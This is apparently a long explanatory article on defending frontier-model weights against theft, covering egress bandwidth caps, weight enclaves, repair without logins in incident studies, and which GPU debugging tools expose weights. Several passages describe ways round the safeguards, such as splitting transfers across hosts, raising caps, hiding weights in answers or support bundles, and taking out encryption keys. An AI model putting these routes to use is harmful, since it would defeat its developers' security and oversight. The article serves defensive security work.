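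*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, sets out this argument in detail. A cap gives less protection to most other secrets, such as source code or dissidents' emails, because they are much smaller than a model. Greenblatt guessed there was a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent all model theft that doesn't involve breaching the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without such a guarantee.

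A cap on outgoing data works the same way against a bribed administrator, a stolen password and an undiscovered software flaw. It is also easy to check. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) says that enforcing a cap should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire that can't carry data faster than the cap allows.

### Moving a terabyte

A terabyte is eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the minimum time a thief would need to send it.

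| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte | Compressed to half the size | Uncompressed, split across ten hosts with a cap each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 3 months |

At the highest of these speeds, a thief could copy the whole model during a single night shift. At 10 megabits per second, the security team would have over a week to find the thief. At the lowest speed, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the thief finished copying it.

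A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could realistically halve the size of some models by rounding their parameters before sending them. A comment on Rinberg and colleagues' article estimates that a model with three trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 8 bits, and 1.5 terabytes if each is stored in 4. Rounding would reduce the size less if the developer already served the model in 4 bits.

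Splitting the transfer across servers can make a much bigger difference. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. If every server had its own cap of 100 kilobits per second, together they could send a gigabit per second, and the theft would take 2.2 hours instead of 2.5 years. A company therefore has to cap the shared connection out of the protected area. If ten hosts share one connection of 10 megabits per second, splitting the transfer among them doesn't make the theft any faster.

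Caps on individual hosts still help against someone with access to only one host. With a cap of one megabit per second, the developer in the night-time example would need 80 days instead of twelve minutes to copy DeepSeek-V4 Pro. In his approved hour, he could copy only 450 megabytes, about 0.05% of the model. However, hosts need fast connections to one another to load weights. If he could first copy the model to another machine with a faster outbound connection, the cap on his own host would not help.

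Greenblatt also suggests making stolen pieces of a model harder to fit together. Reordering a model's neurons consistently doesn't change its answers, so the developer could shuffle them regularly. A thief who took one part of the model on Monday and another on Friday would then have to work out how they matched.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

When Anthropic announced its new security controls in May 2025, it described egress bandwidth controls as more specific to protecting model weights than the others. Egress bandwidth controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic.

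Anthropic called the controls "preliminary". It expected eventually to set limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after seriously compromising its other systems. Introducing the controls had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why. This helped it detect and respond to attacks, because recognising unusual traffic requires knowing what is normal.

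Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* said the controls made large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic was not presenting the cap as sufficient protection against a dishonest on-call engineer. Neither the announcement nor the February report gave the limit in megabits per second, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

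The next risk report still listed egress limits among its ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic had redacted caveats to six of the ten without identifying which six. It also warned that it was adding computing capacity from providers whose security was not equally mature. Uneven security matters for an egress cap because a thief needs only one data centre where the limit is missing or too high.

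In 2025 Anthropic described bandwidth controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case these eventually became necessary. By May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that the company had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. The roadmap does not explain how answers would reach users from these environments.

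### The physical cap in the SL5 draft

A draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues places every system that can read the weights of the most sensitive models inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of an already isolated network. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave the enclave. An administrator who controls every server inside still can't exceed that limit, even if nobody detects the attempt.

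Each enclave must fit within a single building and have no direct network connection to another enclave. Staff must carry any transfer above the limit on encrypted physical media. To save bandwidth, a company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or shorten results before they leave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

The draft doesn't specify a speed limit, and recommends that companies set one according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. It assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where that is not true. This assumption is reasonable for a research model with a few hundred users inside a company, but much less safe for a public service that answers millions of people a day.

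### The data a repair sends out

Repairs often need far more incoming data than outgoing data. New software, firmware and fresh copies of the weights all go to the broken host, so a cap on outgoing data barely slows them. Greenblatt expects traffic from remote logins and similar work to be "tiny in aggregate", though he gives no measurements.

Metrics are the easiest data to fit under a cap. A host that reports 1,000 numbers every ten seconds, at eight bytes each, sends about 6 kilobits per second. A thousand such hosts would send about 6 megabits per second, so a company with a strict cap might combine their measurements before sending them. The sizes in the next table are also assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

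| What leaves | Assumed size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short crash report | 1 megabyte | 1 second | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| One host's logs for a day, compressed | 100 megabytes | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Support bundle for a vendor | 200 megabytes | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Full dump of a host's memory | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 46 days | 1.3 years |

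A crash report lists the error, the software versions and the functions that were running, so it fits under any of these caps. Logs fit too if the company keeps them inside the protected area and lets engineers search them there, because only the matching lines have to leave.

A support bundle is an archive of logs, settings and hardware error records that a vendor's engineers use for diagnosis. Sending one at one megabit per second takes about half an hour, which would be a nuisance during an outage but acceptable for a faulty GPU that staff have already taken out of service. If 1,000 hosts fail together, sending a bundle from each would take almost two days even at 10 megabits per second, so staff should send bundles from only one or two typical hosts.

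Bundles are also a good place to hide stolen data, because few people open a compressed archive to check its contents. But a thief would need 5,000 of these bundles to carry a terabyte, so anyone counting them would notice the theft long before it was complete.

A full memory dump is too large to send out under the limit. It may also contain the model's weights, so it shouldn't leave anyway. Developers who need one would have to analyse it inside the protected area and send out their conclusions.

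### Answers to users

The cap has to leave room for the service's answers, which use far more bandwidth than repairs. Rinberg and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. Sending that much text requires an average of 93 megabits per second. A cap of 10 megabits per second on the whole service would block about nine-tenths of the text. A cap of 93 would still let a thief who used the entire connection copy a model out in a day.

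In practice the cap must be higher than the average, because traffic varies during the day and rises when a data centre takes over users from a failed region, as in the Dublin engineer's first repair. If the company sets the cap at twice the average, a thief could use the spare half to take a terabyte in about a day without delaying any answers, but someone watching the traffic would see it double. A thief who took only 1% of the normal amount would be much harder to spot but would need about 100 days.

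Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat the cap as a way to allow more time for detection. With a cap, a theft that would have finished before anyone reacted can take days or weeks. Monitoring then has to catch the thief, or force the thief to copy the model so slowly that newer models surpass it in the meantime.

Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap. In Greenblatt's design, a small model that the developer can tolerate losing runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each next word of the answer. The protected side sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, and the outer side rebuilds the text. Rinberg and colleagues tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects reduced it to 9%. They roughly calculate that lowering the cap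 to match would increase the minimum time needed for a theft from one day to five or ten.

The researchers also tried having a small model send ten yes-or-no questions to a larger one, so that only ten bits had to leave. This could extend the time to 250 days if it worked reliably. But on the harder tests, the method corrected only 7 to 38% of the small model's mistakes that the larger model could have helped with, so it isn't ready for a public service.

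A thief could also hide pieces of the weights inside answers and collect them by posing as a user. Greenblatt thinks it would be hard to do this quickly without real users noticing strange or poor answers. *Defending Against Model Weight Exfiltration Through Inference Verification*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, builds on Anthropic's upload limits and proposes a more direct check: verifying that the model would have produced the answer. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that does this for its live service.

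### Routes around the cap

A one-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket. Greenblatt proposes a data centre with one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch one another. That would be expensive in a building where technicians replace parts every day. The SL5 draft's encrypted media need similar care, because they give staff a legitimate reason to carry large amounts of data out of the enclave.

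Some network routes may also bypass the capped connection. A server's baseboard management controller usually has its own network connection. In a rented cloud, an administrator might be able to copy a storage volume to another customer's account without sending anything through the inference host. Anthropic separately blocks its systems from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter, which should prevent such a copy.

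Small secrets get through any practical cap. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the model from storage only needs to get the key out of the protected area. A cap also doesn't stop someone from secretly using the model inside the data centre.

The simplest way around a cap on outgoing data is to raise it. If the engineers who repair the hosts also administer the network equipment, one of them could lift the limit, copy the model and then restore the limit. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the limit would stop an engineer from doing this alone. As with changes to a key service's policy, these changes would be rare enough to check carefully, and the approver would see the exact limit requested.

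Giving control of the cap to a separate team adds more protection. Suppose six network engineers control the cap but can't log in to the hosts, while the 32 people in the staffing example can read the weights but can't change the cap. Stealing the weights over the network at full speed would then take one willing person from each group. There are 192 such pairs, compared with 496 among the original 32 people, so with the same invented one-in-a-thousand chance per person, the risk is about 0.02% instead of 0.05%. The thief would also have to recruit someone from another team, whom he probably knows less well.

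If an outage might require a higher limit, the network team must be available at all hours, which means another on-call rotation. A company can reduce the need for emergency increases by allowing short bursts within a fixed daily total. It can also restrict what an emergency change permits. Doubling a cap of 185 megabits per second for one hour would let out at most another 83 gigabytes, about a twelfth of a one-terabyte model. Removing the cap on a connection of ten gigabits per second would let out the whole model in about 13 minutes.

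## Can a serving fleet be repaired without logging in?

Companies keep emergency exceptions, such as a raised cap or a break-glass login, because they expect some faults that staff can't fix any other way. The case for removing logins depends heavily on how often such faults occur. If engineers need a shell on an inference host in one outage out of ten, users will lose many hours of service without it, but if they need it in one out of a thousand, a company could remove it with little effect. The best available evidence comes from two studies of how Microsoft's AI services fail and recover, and from outages at OpenAI, Facebook and Anthropic in which engineers lacked access they wanted.

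### Microsoft's 156 incidents

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines incidents at a large Microsoft service that runs language, vision and speech models. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4. The study covers all 156 incidents rated 2 or 2.5 from April to June 2025. The 2.5 rating is an internal label for incidents as serious as a 2 that engineers resolved during business hours. The study leaves out minor incidents to concentrate on those that affected customers. The sample also contains no incidents rated 0 or 1, so it may be of little use for understanding the worst outages, when a login might matter most.

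Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause, using a rulebook that two people had tested on about a fifth of them. If an incident had several causes, they chose the one that came first in its summary. To check the labels, the team relabelled 31 incidents and got the same label about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89 out of 1.

The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes the answers, caused 94 of the incidents (60%). About 40% of those 94 were timeouts, 29% were shortages of memory or other resources, and 12% were crashes. Infrastructure faults, such as broken servers and faulty deployment templates, caused 31. Model configuration errors, mostly missing or incorrect message headers, caused 25, and operational problems such as badly set alerts caused the remaining six.

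Automatic monitoring caught 115 of the incidents (74%) before a customer reported them. This is encouraging for a fleet without logins, because automatic alarms work without anyone opening a session. The next table shows what ended the incidents. Its last column is an inference from the type of action, since the researchers did not report how engineers carried out each one.

| Action that ended the incident | Incidents | Share | How staff could do it without a login (inferred) |
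|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from monitoring | 75 | 48% | Watch the usual measurements |
| Hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 28% | Release it through the deployment system |
| Adding capacity | 15 | 10% | Start more hosts from a control panel |
| Restarting or rebalancing | 14 | 9% | Restart hosts or move work to healthy ones from a control panel |
| Rerouting traffic | 7 | 4% | Change the routing settings |
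| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 1% | Delete it through the cluster's control system |

Rerouting, rebalancing and extra capacity together eased only 36 incidents, or 23%, though the paper's abstract says they eased many. Twice as many incidents ended without repair, often because the fault was temporary or the service recovered by itself, but an engineer still had to decide not to intervene.

Staff could therefore have carried out all of these remedies from outside the host. But Ranganathan and colleagues don't mention whether anyone logged in. They counted the first action that worked, not the investigation that led to it. If an engineer spent an hour in a shell working out which server to restart, the incident would appear in the table as a restart. The hotfixes seem the most likely to have involved a login, because somebody had to understand the fault well enough to know what to change.

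Engineers would most want to look inside a running program after a crash, a memory leak or an error in the KV cache, the working memory that holds the conversation so far. I estimate that these hard cases make up roughly 17 of the 156 incidents, or 11%. Some timeouts might also be hard cases, but Microsoft dealt with many timeouts by changing how the service handled long requests. After one such change, the share of a customer's requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Engineers can often tell that such a change is needed from measurements of traffic and waiting times.

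Repairs were also slow even with the access Microsoft's engineers had. A quarter of April's incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of May's took more than 49. The researchers attributed much of this to hotfixes, which engineers have to test before release. Adding a new measurement to the host's software might lengthen a two-day repair by a few hours, which is much less serious than the same delay in an outage that a single command could end in ten minutes.

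### The earlier study of generative AI incidents

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period at the same company, from June 2020 to February 2024, in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents for their general statistics. To study causes and remedies, they chose a smaller set of severe incidents with detailed explanations, but Microsoft did not let them publish the size of that set.

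People, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The software caught about 62% of the AI incidents, less than the 74% in the later study. Monitoring may have improved in between, but the earlier figure covers incidents of every severity, and almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. About 11% of the software's alarms about AI services were false. A company that lets software restart hosts automatically has to allow for false alarms, or it will keep restarting healthy hosts.

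The remedies were more varied than in the later study. Improvised fixes ended 22.4% of the severe incidents, and 19.7% ended without help. Engineers ended 15.2% by going back to an earlier version, 13.0% by changing settings, and 12.1% by scaling, restarting or rerouting the infrastructure. Customers or partners fixed 10.0%. New code ended only 7.6%, because writing and releasing it takes too long during an outage.

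Chen and colleagues don't mention logins to hosts either. If shell commands ended some of these incidents, most of those commands are probably among the improvised fixes. The paper's examples of such fixes, though, are blocking a malicious user and limiting how quickly a heavy user could send requests, and neither obviously requires a shell on an inference host.

The study's findings on diagnosis support emergency access more strongly. If a model produces gibberish, for example, engineers have to work out whether the cause is a worn-out GPU, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for other services (Microsoft did not disclose the real unit). But incidents with a written troubleshooting guide ended sooner, and a company could turn many of the steps in such a guide into fixed commands.

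People with access also cause outages. Operator mistakes, such as installing an outdated component or using an expired credential, caused 12.7% of the severe incidents. Misconfiguration, which is also usually human error, caused another 13.1%. Tighter access controls might have prevented some of these incidents, as Google estimated for its own outages.

Microsoft's engineers can request temporary access to its systems. The people making repairs in both studies may therefore have had shell access, so neither study can show how long the same repairs would take without it.

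### Automated repair

Some operators already leave much of the repair of faulty servers to software. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which a small program on every server checks for faults without disturbing running jobs. If a check fails, the fleet's software stops giving the server new jobs. A separate system then tries to repair it, starting with a reboot or a power cycle and handing it to the vendor if necessary. Before returning to service, the server has to pass a test of two to two and a half hours that puts its processors and connections under heavy load. The system also tracks servers that fail the same check twice.

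*SIGMA* (2025) describes a training system on Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the system diagnoses a hardware fault that it can't correct, it opens an urgent ticket with Azure and attaches the diagnostic data. Azure's software then takes the physical server out of use and moves the customer's virtual machine to a healthy one. A person may still need to diagnose the broken server afterwards.

Faults that slow a server down without stopping it are harder to handle. *Guard* (2026) describes a largely automatable procedure for finding and treating such servers in training clusters. The team still relied on a person to retire any server that came back three times in a week, but that decision needs only the server's repair history. Servers should be easier to replace in a serving fleet than in a training cluster, where one slow server can hold up all the others. A host that serves its own copy of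 a model can stop without affecting the rest.

An outage at OpenAI in June 2025 shows that replacement can also work on a large scale. According to OpenAI, a routine operating system update cut many of its GPU servers off from the network. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests from developers' programs failed. Engineers stopped the updates and restored the servers by re-imaging them (overwriting their system software with a fresh copy). An ordinary remote login would not have worked on the servers that had lost their network connection.

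Automation can also cause outages. In one incident, OpenAI found that a safety switch had held back a queue of changes to how its software allocated servers. When the switch reset, the changes all ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, and engineers had to reassign the capacity manually. In another, engineers ended an outage by withdrawing a faulty configuration, but an automated deployment applied it again. OpenAI blamed the second disruption on an undetected bug that had stopped its deployment system from blocking the bad version. A fleet without logins therefore needs a dependable way to pause its automation.

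Some outages require no repairs on the hosts. OpenAI (2026) reported errors over almost seven hours on July 23, 2026, after an infrastructure provider's network maintenance went wrong. The provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second round of failures.

### OpenAI's lockout in December 2024

During an outage on December 11, 2024, OpenAI's engineers knew what was wrong almost immediately but could not get in to fix it. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that the outage lasted from 3:16 p.m. to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time and affected all of the company's services. If all of that time counted as downtime, it would equal about five years of the downtime permitted under a promise of 99.99% availability.

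OpenAI had released a new program to collect measurements from its Kubernetes clusters. A Kubernetes cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the work, such as running models. The program made every server send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and in the largest clusters thousands of servers did so at once and overwhelmed it. The models could have kept running for a while without it, but OpenAI's services relied on the control plane to find one another's network addresses. Each server kept a temporary copy of the addresses, so the services kept working until those copies expired over the next 20 minutes. By then the release had reached most of the fleet. The problem had not shown up in testing because the test cluster was too small.

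Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m., and engineers identified the cause at 3:16. They needed only to remove the new program, but the command to remove it had to go through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane and giving it more computing power, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m., and the last one recovered three hours later. OpenAI attributed the slow recovery to a "locked out effect".

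The company promised to release infrastructure changes in stages and to monitor the clusters more closely during these releases. It said it would test whether its models could keep running without the control plane, make the two less dependent on each other, and practise replacing whole clusters quickly. It also promised break-glass access so that engineers could always reach the control plane.

OpenAI responded to a lockout by adding an emergency route, which is fair evidence for emergency access. But the engineers were locked out of the control plane, and the machines that run it don't have to hold model weights. A company could allow emergency logins to those machines but not to its inference hosts. It would have to restrict what people could do on the control-plane machines, because control of Kubernetes can lead to a shell on the inference hosts, as it can with Talos. In this outage,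 a protected emergency command that removed one named program would probably have been enough.

### Facebook's outage in October 2021

An outage on October 4, 2021 took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for between six and seven hours, and Facebook's engineers lost even their backup routes to the servers. The outage did not involve AI, but it is a good example of what happens when a company has to repair well-protected machines on site.

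According to Facebook (2021), an engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, but it disconnected all of them. Facebook had a tool to block such mistakes, but the tool had a bug. The company's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres. They were designed to treat this as a sign of a faulty connection and withdraw from the internet, and they all did.

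Facebook's engineers lost both their usual connection to the data centres and the separate network meant for emergencies. Many of their tools for investigating outages relied on DNS, so those stopped working too. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict entry procedures delayed them and the equipment was deliberately hard to modify, even with physical access. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cited news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres at all, but Facebook says only that getting in took extra time.

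Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, wrote that the company's protections had "slowed us down", but he thought much better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. Facebook promised better testing and more drills, and said it would look for ways to simulate the loss of its whole internal network, but it did not promise to make its data centres easier to enter.

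Facebook and OpenAI each had an emergency in which engineers' access to the systems they had to repair depended on the system that had failed. Allowing emergency "break-glass" logins would not have helped Facebook, because engineers could not log in over a network that was down. An AI company that wants to rely on emergency access therefore needs a route that shares as little as possible with the rest of its network, and it has to guard that route as carefully as the servers themselves.

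### Anthropic's quality bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, people complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The servers were still responding, so the problem was harder to notice than an outage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the complaints to three faults. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer prompts, another was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, and the last involved a bug in the compiler for those chips.

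According to Anthropic's status page, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became more common from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said on September 12 that it had identified the causes and put mitigations in place. It closed the incident five days later.

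In a postmortem excerpt reproduced by Willison, Anthropic gave two reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy and security rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not easily examine the bad answers. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, including some on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

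This is good evidence that restricting access slows repairs, but weaker evidence that engineers need to log in to hosts. The engineers lacked examples of bad answers, and a system that let users donate conversations could supply those without giving anyone shell access. Anthropic also did not estimate how much of the month's delay came from the privacy rules and how much from poor tests.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a similar round of complaints in 2026 to three changes to the company's coding product and related software. It says the company could immediately confirm that the systems running the models were unaffected. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20, after about a month of investigating. Quick proof that the hosts are healthy saves engineers from asking to log in to them.

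### Automated diagnosis and AI agents

Staff can restart a machine without knowing what caused a fault, but they need to know which machine to restart. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, tested whether software could work that out. They ran copies of a small language model on rented servers with NVIDIA A100 GPUs and introduced four kinds of fault, 30 times each: an overloaded processor, a memory leak, a slow network and a GPU with its power limit halved. They then gave the measurements to 24 diagnostic methods, which had to pick the faulty component out of six.

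One of the simpler methods, NSigma, ranked the faulty component first every time for the overloaded processor, 93% of the time for the slow network and 70% for the memory leak. For the weakened GPU it scored 17%, the same as guessing, and no method got above 37%. The GPU was producing answers more slowly, but the standard readings of how busy it was and how much memory it used had not changed. Several methods also tended to point to the gateway that passed requests to the model, because the delays were visible there, so an operator who trusted them would have replaced a healthy machine.

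An engineer with a shell could have found the weakened GPU by checking its power limit, and so could an engineer without one if the host had been set up to report that limit. The experiment supports part of each side's argument. Standard measurements miss real faults, but one more measurement might have been enough to find this one. For other faults, such as a crash deep inside the GPU's software, engineers may need far more detailed information.

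Language models now help with on-call work too. In the period Ranganathan and colleagues studied, Microsoft's engineers had AI assistants, ICM Analyzer and DRI Copilot, that helped them sort incidents faster, though people still made the decisions in most cases. As companies hand more of this work to AI agents, they have to decide what the agents may do. An agent with a shell on an inference host can read the weights, and so can anyone who takes control of the agent. A company could instead let the agent read measurements, drain and restart hosts, and return to an earlier release, all without access to the weights. Those permissions are enough to attempt most of the remedies in Microsoft's two studies.

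### The data that would settle the question

Microsoft could probably answer much of the question from records it already has. Its incident system lists when each fault began and what ended it, and its Lockbox tool handles engineers' requests for extra access. The company could match records from the two to count the incidents in which someone opened a session on a host that held model weights. Any AI company that records emergency sessions could do the same.

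Counting logins would not show how many were necessary, because engineers may log in out of habit. For each session, a reviewer would have to determine whether the engineer learned something that changed the repair, and whether a control panel could have shown it. The reviewer should also note how long the engineer waited for approval.

The sample would have to be large. If Microsoft reviewed another 156 incidents and found that none had needed a login, the true share that need one could still be as high as 1.9%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no such case among 156. With about 620 incidents a year, that would mean about a dozen repairs a year that needed a shell. The review should include incidents rated 0 and 1, since one long outage of the whole service could harm users more than those dozen incidents combined.

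Counting past logins also can't show what engineers would have done without them. A company could test this by removing logins from randomly chosen regions and comparing repair times there with those elsewhere. It would need to keep an emergency route during the trial and report every use. Fleet-wide outages are too rare for such a trial to catch many, so companies would have to study those through drills like Facebook's. Two teams could work on faults taken from old postmortems that neither had seen, one with a shell and the other with only the control panel. Faults invented for the drill would be less informative, because anyone who can think of a fault in advance can also add a measurement for it.

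## What GPU debugging and profiling tools can read

An engineer who logs in to an inference host usually wants to run a diagnostic tool. If the tool can find the fault without revealing the model's weights, a company could let engineers run it without giving them shell access. NVIDIA's tools range from a command that displays temperatures to a debugger that can print any part of the GPU's memory.

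| Tool | What it reports | Who can use it by default | Can its output contain weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi and DCGM | Temperature, power, memory use, error codes | Any user can read most values, but only administrators can change settings | No |
| Nsight Systems | When each task on the GPU started and ended | Any user, for their own programs | No, but it reveals much of the model's structure |
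| Nsight Compute and CUPTI | Counts of events inside the GPU | Administrators, for the counters | No, but the counts give clues to the structure |
| cuda-gdb | Any memory of a paused program | The account that runs the program, and administrators | Yes, all of them |
| GPU core dump | The GPU's state at the moment of a crash | Nobody until someone switches it on in the program's settings | Yes, unless the settings leave out memory |

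NVIDIA's driver includes the command nvidia-smi, which reports readings from a server's GPUs. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) collects similar readings from a whole fleet and can run health tests. The driver also writes a numbered code to the host's log when a GPU fails. These readings contain none of the model's weights, and staff can use them to identify some faults that are hard to find from outside, such as the halved power limit that Scheinert and colleagues' diagnostic methods mostly missed.

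Nsight Systems records a timeline of a program's work. It shows how much data the program copied to the GPU and how long that took, but not the data itself. It also lists the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, by name and in the order they ran. An engineer could use the timeline to see that a GPU was idle while waiting for the network.

Nsight Compute examines one kernel at a time using performance counters, circuits in the GPU that count events such as memory reads. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page named after the error that users without permission see, explains who can read them. On Linux, administrators once had to either open the counters to every user of the machine or give an engineer very broad rights that also allowed reading the weights. Since driver version R565, a narrower permission for performance monitoring has been enough. With R610, an administrator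 can open the counters to a particular person or group.

This separates the counters from the weights, but Nsight Compute needs access to more than the counters. It loads its own library into the program it measures, and anyone who can do that to the serving program could load a library that reads the weights. A company could avoid giving engineers that access by having its fleet software run the profiler with fixed settings and give them only the report. The report may still contain the company's GPU code, although NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute Release Notes* list an option, added in version 2025.3, to leave out the machine code. The tool also makes kernels run one after another while it measures them, so staff should use it on a host that is not serving users.

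A live debugger can't be separated from the weights in this way, because an engineer using cuda-gdb can pause a program and inspect its variables, which include the weights. In release 13.3, NVIDIA added a setting that pauses the program whenever it starts a kernel. Using that setting on a live service would stop the service from answering.

### A core dump without the weights

A core dump is a file that records a program's memory and state when it crashes, so an engineer can examine the crash later on another machine. *CUDA Core Dump*, a guide by Kaichao You that the vLLM project published in August 2025, explains how to make one for a GPU without saving the model.

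A common fault occurs when a kernel tries to use memory that doesn't belong to it. The faulty kernel is hard to identify because the main processor hands work to the GPU and moves on without waiting. By the time the error comes back, the processor is doing something else, and the error message identifies that instead. The vLLM developers call these messages "basically always incorrect and pretty worthless". An engineer can make the processor wait after each kernel, but if the program has bundled many kernels to run as one unit, the error still identifies only the bundle.

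When core dumps are enabled, the driver saves the GPU's state as soon as a fault occurs. By default, it saves everything the program has in GPU memory. For a large model this comes to hundreds of gibibytes, most of it usually weights. The developers consider a dump of that size impractical, so they recommend settings that leave out the GPU's main memory and several smaller kinds of memory. The resulting file still identifies the kernel, thread and instruction that failed.

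In one demonstration, the developers made a program treat a small array as if it were about a million times longer, and then fill it with ones. The ordinary error message pointed to a later line that printed a result. The dump gave enough information to find the mistake, because it showed that the program had launched the kernel that fills arrays with 40,960 blocks of threads, an enormous number for a small array.

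They also used the method on a real bug. A kernel they had added to vLLM assumed that two of a model's dimensions were always equal, but the two differed in a new model, GLM-4.5V. The error message pointed to the code that combines results from several GPUs, while the dump identified the new kernel. Reading the weights would not have helped, because the fault was in the dimensions.

A similar method works when a program freezes instead of crashing. Kaichao You's follow-up guide, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, shows how to request a dump from a running program by writing to a special file on the host. In his example, the dump took less than a second, contained none of the GPU's main memory, and led to the exact line of an infinite loop.

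This would suit a fleet that no one can log in to. The company could enable such requests when the serving program starts and add a control panel button that creates a dump without the GPU's memory. The developer in California could then look for a stuck kernel at 3 a.m. without opening a shell.

### Who controls what a dump contains

Core dumps are off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. When enabled, they include all the memory the driver can reach, except any kinds the settings exclude. A log-only setting records fault details without creating a dump file.

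The serving program can choose these settings in its own code, but environment variables set at start-up permanently override that choice. Whoever controls how the program starts therefore decides what a dump contains. On a locked-down host, the company can put safe settings in its signed software, and the program can't loosen them later. On an ordinary host, anyone who can edit the start-up file and restart the service can turn on full dumps.

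A dump that leaves out the GPU's memory can still contain a few weights, because registers hold the numbers that each thread is working on, and NVIDIA lists no setting to exclude them. An H100 has about 35 megabytes of registers, so dumps from eight H100s could contain at most about 0.03% of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which is probably too little to help a thief.

The program's main memory is a greater risk. By default, a GPU fault also produces a core dump of the CPU side of the program, and the settings that exclude GPU memory do not apply to it. This dump might contain users' prompts, encryption keys and any weights that the loading software left in memory. The vLLM developers found little useful information in these dumps. NVIDIA has a setting that avoids them by keeping the program running after the fault, but the developers found that the program could then continue with corrupted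 data. Companies can limit the dumps more safely through the operating system.

GPU core dumps can't diagnose every fault. A hardware failure in the connection between GPUs does not trigger one, because no single thread caused it. A request for more GPU memory than is available does not trigger one either. A model that gives poor answers without crashing, as Anthropic's did in 2025, also produces no dump. For complicated memory errors, the vLLM developers still recommend reproducing the fault in a small test program and using a more specialised tool.

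The developers also advise against enabling core dumps on live systems, because the extra checks slow the GPU down. An NVIDIA setting avoids this slowdown, but it may let a faulty thread finish before the driver catches it. The developers recommend enabling dumps only once an engineer can reliably reproduce the error.

An engineer who can reproduce an error can usually do so on a test machine, and may not need the model's real weights. vLLM can start a model with random weights, and a bug caused by the wrong dimensions will still appear. Random weights may hide other bugs. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the weights determine which parts of the model process each word, so random weights would distribute the work differently.

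### What performance counters reveal

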